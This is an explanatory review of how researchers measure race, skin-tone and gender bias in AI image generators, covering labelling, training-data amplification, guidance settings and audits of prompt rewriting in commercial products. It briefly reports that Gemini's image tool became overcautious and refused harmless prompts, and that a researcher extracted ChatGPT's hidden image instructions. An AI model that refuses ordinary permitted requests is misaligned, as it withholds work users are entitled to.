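People who label generated images agree less about race than about gender. For *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four people labelled pictures from DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race.

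Some of this disagreement arises because a face can fit several categories. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compared two people's labels with a classifier's on 648 real pictures from a large training dataset. The two people tended to confuse the same racial groups as the classifier did, so replacing software with people would not remove the uncertainty.

Accuracy also depends on the list of categories. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses only white, Black, Asian and Indian, partly to keep the classifier reliable, so it has no category for people who look Latino or Middle Eastern.

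### Measuring skin tone

Skin tone seems easier to measure, because it is a colour. Most researchers use one of two scales. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, which dermatologists define by how easily skin burns or tans. A generated image can't show this, so researchers who report Fitzpatrick types for generated people are matching colours instead. The scale was also designed mainly for white patients and distinguishes poorly between darker tones. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk scale, which has ten shades from light to dark, to cover the full range of human skin.

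Light is the main difficulty, since an orange lamp or a deep shadow changes the colour of every pixel. Balestri tried to correct for this before measuring:

1. Software evened out the contrast in lightness and averaged the result with the original picture.
2. It took the brightest pixels in the background to be white and shifted all the colours to match.
3. It selected the skin of the face, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
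4. It sorted the selected pixels into four colours, averaged the most common ones and found the nearest shade on each scale.

The first step changes lightness, the main thing being measured, so it could make dark and light faces look more alike. The second step fails if the brightest part of the background isn't white. A cream wall, for example, would make the software add too much blue.

Make-up can also distort the skin-tone measurements. Women had darker measured skin than men in both models' images, and Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush or contouring on their cheeks, which the software counts as skin. Make-up may explain some of the gap between the models too. For "a person", Gemini's people averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale and GPT's averaged 3.5, but 99% of Gemini's were women, compared with 36% of GPT's. Comparing only the women, or measuring only foreheads, would help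 to separate the effect of make-up from skin tone.

A bad photograph can misrepresent a real person's skin tone, but a generated person has no skin tone outside the image for a correction to recover. Researchers can at best estimate the skin tone viewers would see after allowing for the lighting.

### When race labels and skin tones disagree

Balestri's race labels and skin measurements don't match well. DeepFace labelled none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images as Black or Asian and only 65 as Latino or Middle Eastern. But about 245 of the 1,600 had skin that measured as Fitzpatrick type IV or darker, so DeepFace must have labelled at least 180 of those people "white".

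GPT's pictures have the opposite problem. DeepFace labelled 38 people as Black, but only about four of GPT's 1,600 people had skin that measured as type IV, and none measured darker. At least 34 of the people labelled Black therefore had skin that measured as type III or lighter.

Some mismatch is normal because viewers also judge race by facial features and hair, so a person with tanned skin can look white and one with light skin can look Black. But 34 mismatches out of 38 are hard to explain this way. They suggest that the colour correction makes dark skin look too light, that DeepFace labels the wrong faces "Black", or both. Gemini's results could mean that DeepFace labels too many people white, or that the model generated white people with tans and warm make-up.

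Balestri reports no comparison with human labels that could show how accurate DeepFace's labels are, so the 96% figure is the share of people DeepFace labelled white. Probably few of the people would look Black or East Asian to a viewer, but the exact share who would look white is uncertain.

### Skin tone and income

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) tested their labellers before using one. They had three vision-language models label 1,515 photographs, taken in varied lighting, of 19 real people whose shades on the Monk skin tone scale were known. They also recruited visitors to university buildings in Munich, 60 of whom finished labelling 108 photographs each.

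GPT-5 mini was off by 0.93 shades on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite by 0.98 and GPT-4o mini by 1.35. People were off by 1.46 on average, and the most accurate person by 1.20. GPT-4o mini's figure leaves out about a quarter of the photographs because the model gave no usable answer for them.

Maurya and colleagues then used GPT-5 mini to label 2,515 generated portraits. The prompts covered 210 occupations and asked for a person from a "high income" or "low income" family, posed for an identity card. A stricter version of each prompt also asked for no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background. Higher numbers in the table mean darker skin on the Monk scale.

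| Image generator | Average, high income | Average, low income | Difference, basic prompt | Difference, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.65 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.69 | 1.52 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

All three generators produced people with darker skin when given low-income prompts. This finding agrees with the results for "poor" in models from 2022, and is based on far more pictures from much newer models.

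GPT-5 mini's typical error is more than half as large as most of these differences. Random errors average out over hundreds of portraits, but errors linked to income would not. For example, the low-income portraits might have duller lighting, or GPT-5 mini might label shabbily dressed people as having darker skin. Most of the difference remained under the stricter prompts, which is evidence against make-up and background as the main cause but doesn't rule out a stereotype in the labeller. Researchers could test for one by giving GPT-5 mini only a patch of skin from each face. The earlier test also used real photographs of just 19 people, so its error rate may not hold for generated faces.

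Maurya and colleagues also divide the scale into light (1 to 5) and dark (6 to 10), and class 96% of the high-income portraits and 69% of the low-income ones as light. These percentages are less reliable than the averages because many of the low-income portraits were close to the boundary. Their median shade was 5 for GPT-5 Image mini. A labeller that judged every face one shade darker would move all the 5s into the dark group but leave the difference between the averages unchanged.

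Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, show how general this problem is. They trained image generators on photographs of celebrities, then used the same classifier on real and generated faces to compare the share with each trait. The smallest average difference was 0.7 percentage points for traits with a fairly clear boundary, such as wearing glasses, and 3.3 points for traits on a spectrum, such as looking young. Many faces lie close to the cut-off for such traits, so a slight change in the pictures moves a lot of them across it.

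### The objection to reading gender from a picture

Some researchers object to automatic gender labels however accurate they are. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, sort the objections into three groups:

- **The act of labelling.** Software that assigns a gender to people overrides their own account of who they are. It can misgender them, and governments or companies can use it to police them.
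- **The norms behind the labels.** The software has to treat some faces, hairstyles or clothes as male and others as female, which strengthens those expectations.
- **The categories.** A choice between "man" and "woman" leaves out everyone else.

Dong and Wang accept all three objections and conclude that predicting gender is always illegitimate to some degree, in the sense that it restricts people's freedom to determine their own gender. But they treat validity, whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture, as a separate question. A method can be objectionable and still measure a disparity correctly, just as an oppressive state could classify people accurately and still have no right to do so.

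They use "imputation" for predictions that serve only to describe a pattern across a group. They argue that some discrimination depends on how people look to others, whatever their identity. For example, a nonbinary person whom a harasser takes for a woman can suffer the same harassment that women do. Perceived gender is therefore the right thing to record when measuring that kind of sexism.

Generated pictures are one of their case studies, and the argument is most convincing there. An invented person has only a perceived gender, so nobody can misgender them and the label is not a proxy for a hidden fact. The objections about norms and categories remain, because a study that counts long-haired people as women still relies on that association and helps to spread it.

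A label for perceived gender can also depend on who assigns it. Two researchers, or a classifier trained on celebrities, may label a picture differently than the people who see it in a brochure would. Dong and Wang recommend defining the perception narrowly, collecting labels from people in a suitable position to judge, using cues such as clothing and hairstyle instead of facial structure alone, and drawing conclusions only about groups of pictures.

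They also advise against turning a classifier's scores into yes-or-no labels before averaging. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 people a 60% chance of looking like a man. Labelling each person with the likelier option gives 100 men, while averaging the scores gives an estimate of 60. Averaging is better only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of people who score 60% look like men to viewers.

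Dong and Wang limit their argument to gender, though they think much of it may apply to other attributes. Applied to race, the argument would support counting how viewers see the people in generated pictures, but viewers could still disagree about a person's race.

### Grouping pictures without labelling people

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid labels by comparing collections of pictures instead of classifying individuals. They tested DALL-E 2 and two early versions of Stable Diffusion.

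In one study, researchers first generated pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity. Software turned each picture into a list of numbers and sorted similar pictures into clusters. The researchers then generated pictures of people in different professions and assigned each picture to the most similar cluster. The more clusters a model's pictures of a profession are spread over, the more varied the people it draws.

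Pictures from prompts that named a group were spread fairly evenly over the clusters, while pictures of professions were much more concentrated. On one version of the diversity score, DALL-E 2 scored 3.35 for prompts that named a group but only 1.36 for professions. The two versions of Stable Diffusion scored 1.86 and 2.30 for professions. Luccioni and colleagues also found that the results for all three systems correlated with US labour statistics but under-represented marginalised groups. These systems are now old, so the method is more relevant today than the scores.

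The diversity score needs no gender or race labels, but they are needed to say who is missing. Someone has to decide from a cluster's images, or from the prompts that produced them, that it represents, say, white men. Dong and Wang point out that this approach avoids some of the problems with direct classification but probably cannot avoid prediction completely.

The clusters also depend on how the models draw each group when a prompt names it. If a model gives every Native American person a feathered headdress, the Native American cluster will partly represent headdresses. A picture of a Native American accountant in a suit might then go to a different cluster, and the study would undercount Native Americans among accountants. The number of clusters also matters, since using fewer, larger clusters can merge distinct groups.

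### People who fit no binary label

Lyu and colleagues gave their labellers an "others" category for people who looked neither male nor female, but according to the published totals, every picture was labelled male, female or unclear. They then excluded the unclear pictures from the bias score, which removed people whose gender was hard to read as well as empty rooms. None of the seven detectors could recognise a third gender, although CLIP-Uncertain could return "uncertain".

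Some researchers give labellers more options. The labellers for *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* could record a person's gender as ambiguous. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), three people labelled each generated video and could choose "Other" or "Can't answer". The majority decided the final label, so one person's "Other" would be lost if the remaining two chose "woman".

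More label options help with androgynous people but not with nonbinary people in general, because nonbinary is an identity with no particular look. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a count of zero that a model leaves nonbinary people out, even with a better classifier. Dong and Wang use the writer Julia Serano's distinction between sexism against women and femininity and sexism against people who depart from gender norms. They argue that imputed gender can be used to measure the first kind but is unsuitable for the second, except possibly for discrimination against people who visibly depart from those norms.

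Researchers can instead name the group in the prompt, as Ghosh and Caliskan did with "a person of nonbinary gender". The images then show how a model depicts nonbinary people, which may itself be a stereotype, but not how often they appear when the prompt leaves gender open.

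## Comparisons of generated images with training data

A prompt that doesn't mention gender can still affect which gender the model draws. Many captions in a model's training data say "female mechanic" and many just say "mechanic", and the pictures with each kind of caption differ. If a model draws few women as mechanics, the training data may contain few pictures of them, caption writers may tend to mention gender when a mechanic is a woman, or the model may exaggerate a pattern in the data.

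Telling these explanations apart requires the training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose developers trained them on LAION, a public collection of links to captioned web images. For each of 62 occupations, the researchers generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts: "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]", "A photo of a/an [occupation] smiling" and "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work". They also took a random sample of 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. They labelled both sets with the same software, and its labels matched the majority view of human labellers in 98% of the pictures checked.

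Their measure of amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training pictures. A positive result means that the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures. Other researchers use "amplification" for a comparison with the real workforce, as Bianchi and colleagues did. As Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias*, that comparison can't show whether a model exaggerated its training data or just copied it.

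### Two kinds of caption

Seshadri and colleagues introduce the problem with a simplified example in which women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. These shares are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points, which looks like strong amplification.

Women make up 40% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions mention gender and 10% in those whose captions don't. If the two groups contain equal numbers of engineers, the overall share is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25%. The prompt doesn't mention gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that don't mention it either. The training share is then 10%, the same as the generated share, so A is zero.

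These round numbers are for illustration. In the actual sample, women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the training pictures and 0% to 11% of those in the generated pictures, depending on the prompt and the model version.

The two kinds of caption differ because of reporting bias: caption writers are more likely to mention a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave the person's gender, compared with only 30% of pictures of male mechanics. If f and m are these shares for women and men, then

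ratio of women to men where the caption omits gender = overall ratio × (1 − f)/(1 − m).

For mechanics, the second factor is 0.32/0.70, or about 0.46. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample, so they should be about 9% of the mechanics whose captions omit gender. Only 1.6% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for "A photo of the face of a mechanic" showed women. Reporting bias therefore explains a little over half of the 16-point gap between the training images and the generated ones.

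Some captions give a person's gender for reasons other than its being unusual. Seshadri and colleagues counted a caption as gendered if it contained a word such as "woman", a pronoun such as "his", or a first name that software could classify as male or female. By this definition, 59.5% of the captions were gendered. They include captions such as "Brad Draper, percussion teacher", whose writer was only naming the person. Leaving out captions with names probably also removes many news photographs and leaves a larger share of stock photographs, which may show a different mix of people. So the effect of leaving out gendered captions isn't purely a measure of reporting bias.

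### Making the comparison fairer

Captions and prompts differ in other ways. Training captions with the word "president" were often about the presidents of companies, clubs or basketball teams, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also tried using only the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest in wording to the prompt, as measured by a language model. For "teacher", these included "Picture of a teacher in the classroom".

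The table shows the average amplification in percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Training pictures used for comparison | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of" | "A portrait photo of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Only captions that omit gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
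| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared with both restrictions. The results were similar for version 1.5, where amplification fell from 12.07 to 3.59 points. For version 1.4, the remaining amplification was still statistically significant for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts, but no longer for "face" and "smiling".

Choosing captions by similarity can introduce its own bias, because the language model that measures similarity may have gender associations. It might rate some captions as closer to the prompt because they describe typically male or female scenes. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge this risk and avoided the text software built into Stable Diffusion because of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that Seshadri and colleagues' search also misses pictures whose captions don't name the occupation. The caption of a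 surgeon's photograph, for example, might give only a name and a hospital.

*Fair Diffusion* (2023) instead selects LAION pictures by how well the image itself matches the prompt. It also finds no consistent amplification for individual occupations. For example, the generated pictures had about the same gender skew as the training data for "coach" and a smaller skew for "designer".

### Occupations that switch sides

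Seshadri and colleagues exclude from the table's averages any occupation that leans one way in the training pictures and the other way in the generated ones, because a reversal doesn't fit their definition of amplification. Five occupations reversed with every prompt and in both versions: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor.

More occupations switched with individual prompts, including 14 of the 62 in the published figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the "face" prompt. The share of women in those 14 differed between the training and generated pictures by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 12 for the other 48. Women were 30% of the surgeons in the training sample but 83% in the generated pictures. For writers, the share rose from 30% to 73%.

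Reporting bias can't easily explain these results. If caption writers mention gender more often for female surgeons, as they do for female mechanics, a prompt that omits gender should produce fewer than 30% women. The 1.11 points of amplification left for this prompt is an average over only the occupations whose gender skew kept the same direction. It leaves out the biggest mismatches, so it shouldn't be taken to mean that the model copies its training data closely.

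### Real captions as prompts

Researchers can use training captions as prompts instead of looking for captions that resemble their prompts. When Seshadri and colleagues did this with the captions from their original sample, generating ten images for each, the average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 0.68.

Part of this agreement is guaranteed because most of the captions gave the person's gender, and the generated pictures matched it 98% of the time. Captions that omitted gender are a better test, and the average amplification for those was 2.05 points. Both amplification figures were significantly different from zero but small compared with the original 12.57.

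However, many captions that don't explicitly mention gender still contain clues, such as "muscular bearded athlete". Captions also describe clothes, places and activities that people associate with men or women. The experiment shows that the model reproduces the overall gender balance of its training pictures when prompted with the details in their captions. The experiment shows less about how the model responds to a short prompt without such details.

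### The skew that remains

The fairer comparisons explain why generated pictures differ from training pictures, but someone who asks Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a picture of an engineer will still almost always get a man.

About two-thirds of the model's skew was already present in the training pictures, before adjusting for captions. For the "face" prompt and the 48 occupations whose skew had the same direction in the training and generated pictures, the training pictures were on average 22.6 percentage points from an even split and the generated ones 32.8. The way people caption pictures may account for most of the remaining third.

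Seshadri and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the bias by rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. In the engineer example, if captions mentioned gender equally often for men and women, the share of women for a prompt that omits gender would rise from 10% to 25%. Getting closer to an even split would require different training images or a change to the model.

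The results also clarify what an underspecified prompt measures. For a model that copies its data perfectly, the count estimates

P(woman | the caption names the job and omits gender),

which is usually different from the share of women among all training pictures of the job. The count reflects both who is in the pictures and what caption writers chose to mention. Reporting bias could have the same effect on race. If writers mention a person's race mainly when the person isn't white, a prompt that omits race will mostly match pictures of white people. Seshadri and colleagues measured only gender, so their figures don't show how large that effect is.

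### How guidance can exaggerate a skew

Another possible cause is guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step of removing noise, the software runs the model twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

guided prediction = empty + w × (prompt − empty).

With w = 1, the empty prompt cancels out and guidance is off. The usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5.

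In an idealised case, guidance has a simple effect on the mix of people. Suppose that the pictures of men and women differ only in how well each group matches the prompt. Then

guided ratio of women to men = (ratio for the prompt)^w ÷ (ratio for the empty prompt)^(w − 1).

Suppose that a prompt gives 25% women without guidance and the empty prompt gives an even split. The ratio of women to men is 1 to 3 for the prompt and 1 to 1 for the empty prompt, so the empty prompt doesn't affect the guided ratio. With w = 7.5, the guided ratio is (1/3)^7.5, or about one woman for every 3,800 men.

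The last column of the table shows a less obvious case, where the prompt produces mostly images of women but the empty prompt produces an even higher proportion of them.

| Guidance, w | Women, if the prompt gives 25% and the empty prompt 50% | Women, if the prompt gives 55% and the empty prompt 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (off) | 25% | 55% |
| 2 | 10% | 47% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 7.5 | 0.03% | 12% |

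Guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompt and the empty prompt, so it doesn't always favour the majority and can even turn a majority into a minority. This might explain some of the occupations whose majority reversed in Stable Diffusion 1.4, though nobody has tested it on them.

Real models are much less skewed than the formula predicts. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 at five guidance settings up to 12.5. Even at the most skewed setting for each job, the average distance from an even split was 32.5 points. If the formula held exactly, most jobs would be close to the maximum of 50.

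The difference has two main causes. First, guidance acts on individual pictures, and the groups overlap in how well their pictures match the prompt. A picture of a woman with a hard hat and blueprints may match "engineer" better than a picture of a man in a plain shirt, so strong guidance can favour the picture of the woman. Second, the formula describes an ideal distribution at each level of noise, but the software makes a series of small local adjustments that don't add up to exactly that distribution. For example, once the early steps have produced the outline of a woman, later guidance may make her look more like an engineer without turning her into a man.

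Guidance may also help explain why real captions produced so little amplification. When every picture comes from the same prompt, guidance pushes them all in the same direction. With many different captions, it pushes some towards men and others towards women. Suppose that a quarter of the captions each give 90% women without guidance and the rest each give 10%, for an average of 30%. If guidance pushes every caption to either 0% or 100% women, the average falls only to 25%. For a single prompt that gives 30% women, guidance would reduce the share to about 0.2% in the idealised case where an empty prompt gives equal numbers of men and women.

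### Experiments that change the guidance

In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers, with 1,000 pictures per job at each of five guidance settings. Lower guidance reduced the share of the majority gender, but the pictures also matched the prompt less well.

Kim and colleagues' 2026 study covered 33 jobs and newer models. In FLUX.2, released in 2025, the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across five settings averaged 15.9 points per job. With a correction designed to keep the shares constant, the difference fell to 8.4 points, so chance probably explains at most about half of the original difference.

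Another experiment used fully controlled training data, made up of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The digits stood for jobs and the colours for gender. The share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. With guidance off, the generated shares were about 2 percentage points from the training shares. The gap grew as guidance increased, and about two-thirds of the change came between the two lowest settings.

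The digit experiment shows that a model can reproduce the proportions in its training data and that guidance can distort them. Zhang and colleagues' models, which used neither captions nor guidance, also stayed close to their training data. Both experiments used small models and simple data, so large text-to-image models may match their data less closely.

Guidance may also explain the finding by Girrbach and colleagues that models exaggerate male majorities more consistently than female ones. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance for 25 jobs and four prompt templates. In FLUX.2, higher guidance strengthened the majority in 96% of cases where most real workers are men, but in only 40% of cases where most are women. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 were much closer, at 75% and 71%.

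The researchers attribute the asymmetry to an empty prompt that favours women. In FLUX.2, guidance tended to reduce the share of women if it started below about 63% and raise it if it started above. According to the formula, this turning point equals the share of women for the empty prompt. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, the turning point moved to 50% and the asymmetry shrank. This is good evidence for their explanation because they changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect. The explanation also implies that a developer who adds more women to the training data could end up with more men in images of some jobs because of guidance.

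For race, the effect of higher guidance in Stable Diffusion 3 varied by occupation. It increased the majority group's share in images of authors, but increased a minority group's share in images of singers and scientists.

Like guidance, the number of steps a model takes to remove noise can affect the gender balance of its images. Roos and colleagues varied this number while asking Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. The share of women at its lowest (1.3%) was therefore about a quarter of its highest (5.1%). In smaller models with known training data, the same trained model could be less skewed than its data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance.

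Roos and colleagues therefore ask which settings show what a model has learned. They suggest using a very large number of steps, because that follows the model's predictions most exactly. The equivalent for guidance would be to turn it off. But most users see images made with the usual settings, so a study of what users get should use those. A study that makes claims about both what the model has learned and what users get needs to test both kinds of settings.

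### Newer work with open training data

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* extended the comparison from 62 occupations to thousands of words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". Software labelled the perceived gender of about 200 million people in the dataset. For each word, the study calculated the share of women in training pictures whose captions contained it, then compared this with the share in 100 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

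A straight line fitted to the training shares explained 64% of the variation between words for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. Words that accompany more pictures of women in the training data tend to produce more images of women. This is strong evidence that the models' gender associations come largely from their data. The link isn't exact, because the developers trained these models on subsets of a larger LAION collection.

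The share of variation that a straight line explains, 64%, doesn't measure amplification. If a model doubled every word's distance from an even gender split, a line would explain 100% of the variation, as it would if the model matched the training data exactly. The study also used every caption that contained a given word, including captions that stated a gender. Differences in how often captions state a gender could therefore account for some of the 36% that the line doesn't explain.

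The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. But the labels show that in pictures whose captions contained words related to crime, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level, and the share who looked Black was about 50% higher. This fits the pictures of "a terrorist" and "a thug" that Bianchi and colleagues got from Stable Diffusion. However, the calculation combines 63 crime words, so it doesn't show whether either of those words has these associations on its own.

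### Models with undisclosed training data

If a developer keeps its training pictures and captions secret, nobody outside the company can calculate T, the share of women in those pictures. A sample of the web is a poor substitute because developers choose which pictures to keep, may use some more often than others, and may rewrite the captions. These choices could change the mix of people and how often captions mention gender.

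Developers may let anyone download a model without publishing its training data. Kim and colleagues could change the guidance in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, but they couldn't find out why the empty prompt seemed to favour women, because neither developer has published the data. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*. Stable Diffusion XL generated only one gender for eight of the ten occupations they tested, compared with two of ten for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they could only guess at the cause because the developer of Stable Diffusion XL hadn't disclosed the details of its training.

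Even Stable Diffusion 1.4 isn't fully open, because it uses CLIP to turn prompts into numbers and CLIP's training data isn't public. Seshadri and colleagues therefore couldn't separate associations that came from LAION from those that came with CLIP. Links in LAION also stop working over time. By September 2022, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* could recover only about 91% of that dataset.

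Outside researchers can study the effect of guidance more fully if the developer cooperates. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose that the developer generate pictures at several guidance settings and give an auditor the intermediate steps, seeds and other details. The auditor checks this material and uses part of it to train a small model that predicts the mix of people at each setting. The result is the largest gap between that mix and a chosen target at any setting.

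The auditor also needs a margin of error. Under the formula Rahman and colleagues use for direct counts, 1,000 pictures at each of five settings would estimate the largest gap to within about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Their method depends on honest records from the developer and covers only the generated pictures. To separate amplification from the effects of how captions are written, the auditor would also need the training captions and their pictures.

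## Audits of commercial products

A researcher who tests ChatGPT or Gemini from outside usually can't see the training captions, the guidance setting or even the text that reached the image model. In such a product, a language model may rewrite the user's prompt, an image model draws the picture, and filters may block the request or the result. Any of these can change who appears in the picture, and the researcher can't tell which one did from the finished pictures alone.

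Suppose that an image model always follows a gender named in the text. Then

share of women = r + u × d,

where r is the share of rewritten prompts that name a woman, u is the share that name no gender, and d is the share of women the model draws for those. If the rewriter names a woman in 40% of prompts, a man in 40% and no gender in 20%, and the model draws 5% women when left to itself, the product shows 41% women. A product with no rewriter and a model that draws 41% women gives the same count. But the first product has a strong male default, which would return if the company switched the rewriting off.

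### Separating the parts

An auditor can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Send the same prompts through the app and through the programming interface (API), which other software uses to reach the model. A difference points to the software around the model.
2. Save the rewritten prompt wherever the API returns it, and count how many rewrites name a gender or ethnicity.
3. Give the original and rewritten prompts to a downloadable model that has no rewriter, and compare the pictures.
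4. Record every refusal.
5. Repeat everything on several dates.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, used the second, third and fourth steps of the same method to study how DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 depict countries rather than gender. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and sent each one with no location and then with 31 combinations of location and local language. The APIs returned the rewritten prompts, which the companies' websites don't show.

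The rewriters added snow, pine and birch to prompts about Finland, even when the subject was advertising or politics. They added pyramids and sphinxes to prompts about Egypt. After rewriting, prompts set in the United States were the most similar to prompts with no location.

To test whether these words affected the pictures, Urman and colleagues took the prompts for four English-speaking countries, both the originals and GPT Image 1.5's rewrites, and gave them to two downloadable models. Kangaroos and the outback were typical of the Australian pictures only when the models received the rewritten prompts. For India, the models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too, but marigolds became typical only with the rewritten ones. The comparison thus separated the stereotypes contributed by the rewriter from those contributed by the image models.

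This experiment shows how the rewritten prompts affect two other image models, but not how much they affect GPT Image 1.5's own output, because users can't turn off its rewriting. The test used GPT-5.4 nano as the rewriter, and the ChatGPT app may use a different one. Auditors also depend on companies to reveal the rewritten text. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but xAI withdrew access to its rewritten prompts.

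Rewriting prompts can also make pictures more varied. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had a language model rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. The people in the pictures became more diverse without any change to the image models, but elaborate prompts sometimes led to pictures that strayed from the user's intent. Downloadable models can come with a rewriter too. According to *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, the default instructions for SANA1.5 are to produce an "Enhanced prompt" with more visual detail. A researcher who runs such a model with its default settings is therefore testing the rewriter as well as the image model.

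The test should be repeated because companies can change these instructions without notice. *ChatGPT image bias*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), relays Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's account of instructions that Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions required ChatGPT to specify the gender and ancestry of people in image descriptions, and to give different ancestries equal probability. A month later, that rule was gone. Counts from before and after the change could differ even if the image model stayed the same.

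### What companies have changed

OpenAI announced its first change of this kind in July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. When a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system would now produce images of people who better reflected the world's population. OpenAI applied the technique "at the system level" and did not explain how it worked. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting figure, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

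Company decisions also affect the image model itself. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reported that filtering the training pictures had created or amplified demographic biases. The company's later *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document describing the system's risks and tests, says one reason was that filters for sexual content removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. OpenAI made the broad filters less strict for DALL·E 3, partly to reduce this bias.

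The same card describes prompt rewriting in unusual detail. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial and found that the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female. It then tuned ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions of people when rewriting prompts. Early versions overdid this, sometimes adding people to scenes that had none or giving human traits to non-human things.

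OpenAI scored six versions of its prompt rewriting on how well they followed its guidelines. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, partly to keep the product fast. OpenAI says the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so they don't measure how varied the pictures were.

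### When a prompt implies ethnicity without naming it

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). It also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended the image tool within weeks of its launch (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, 22 February 2024).

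The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range, and that the system had become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan distinguished the Gemini app from Imagen 2, the image model underneath it, but didn't say whether the tuning rewrote prompts or worked in some other way. Outsiders can therefore use the episode to judge the app but not Imagen 2.

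The idea of an underspecified prompt has a weakness, because a prompt can imply an attribute without stating it. A request for a picture of Nazi soldiers need not mention ethnicity, for example, but the historical setting implies it. A rule based only on missing words, like the condition OpenAI described in 2022, would treat this request the same as "firefighter". Under the ideal of "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the pictures should vary only as much as the text allows, which in this case is little.

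Many prompts fall between these two cases. "A surgeon in 1950s London" makes some people much more likely than others without ruling anyone out. An audit should therefore include prompts that call for a wide range of people, a narrow range, and something in between. If an auditor tests only the first kind, a product that varies the people it depicts at random will look ideal.

### Three platforms at two dates

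In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) tested DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. They preregistered their predictions and planned analysis. They generated 1,344 pictures, half in early March 2025 and half about four weeks later.

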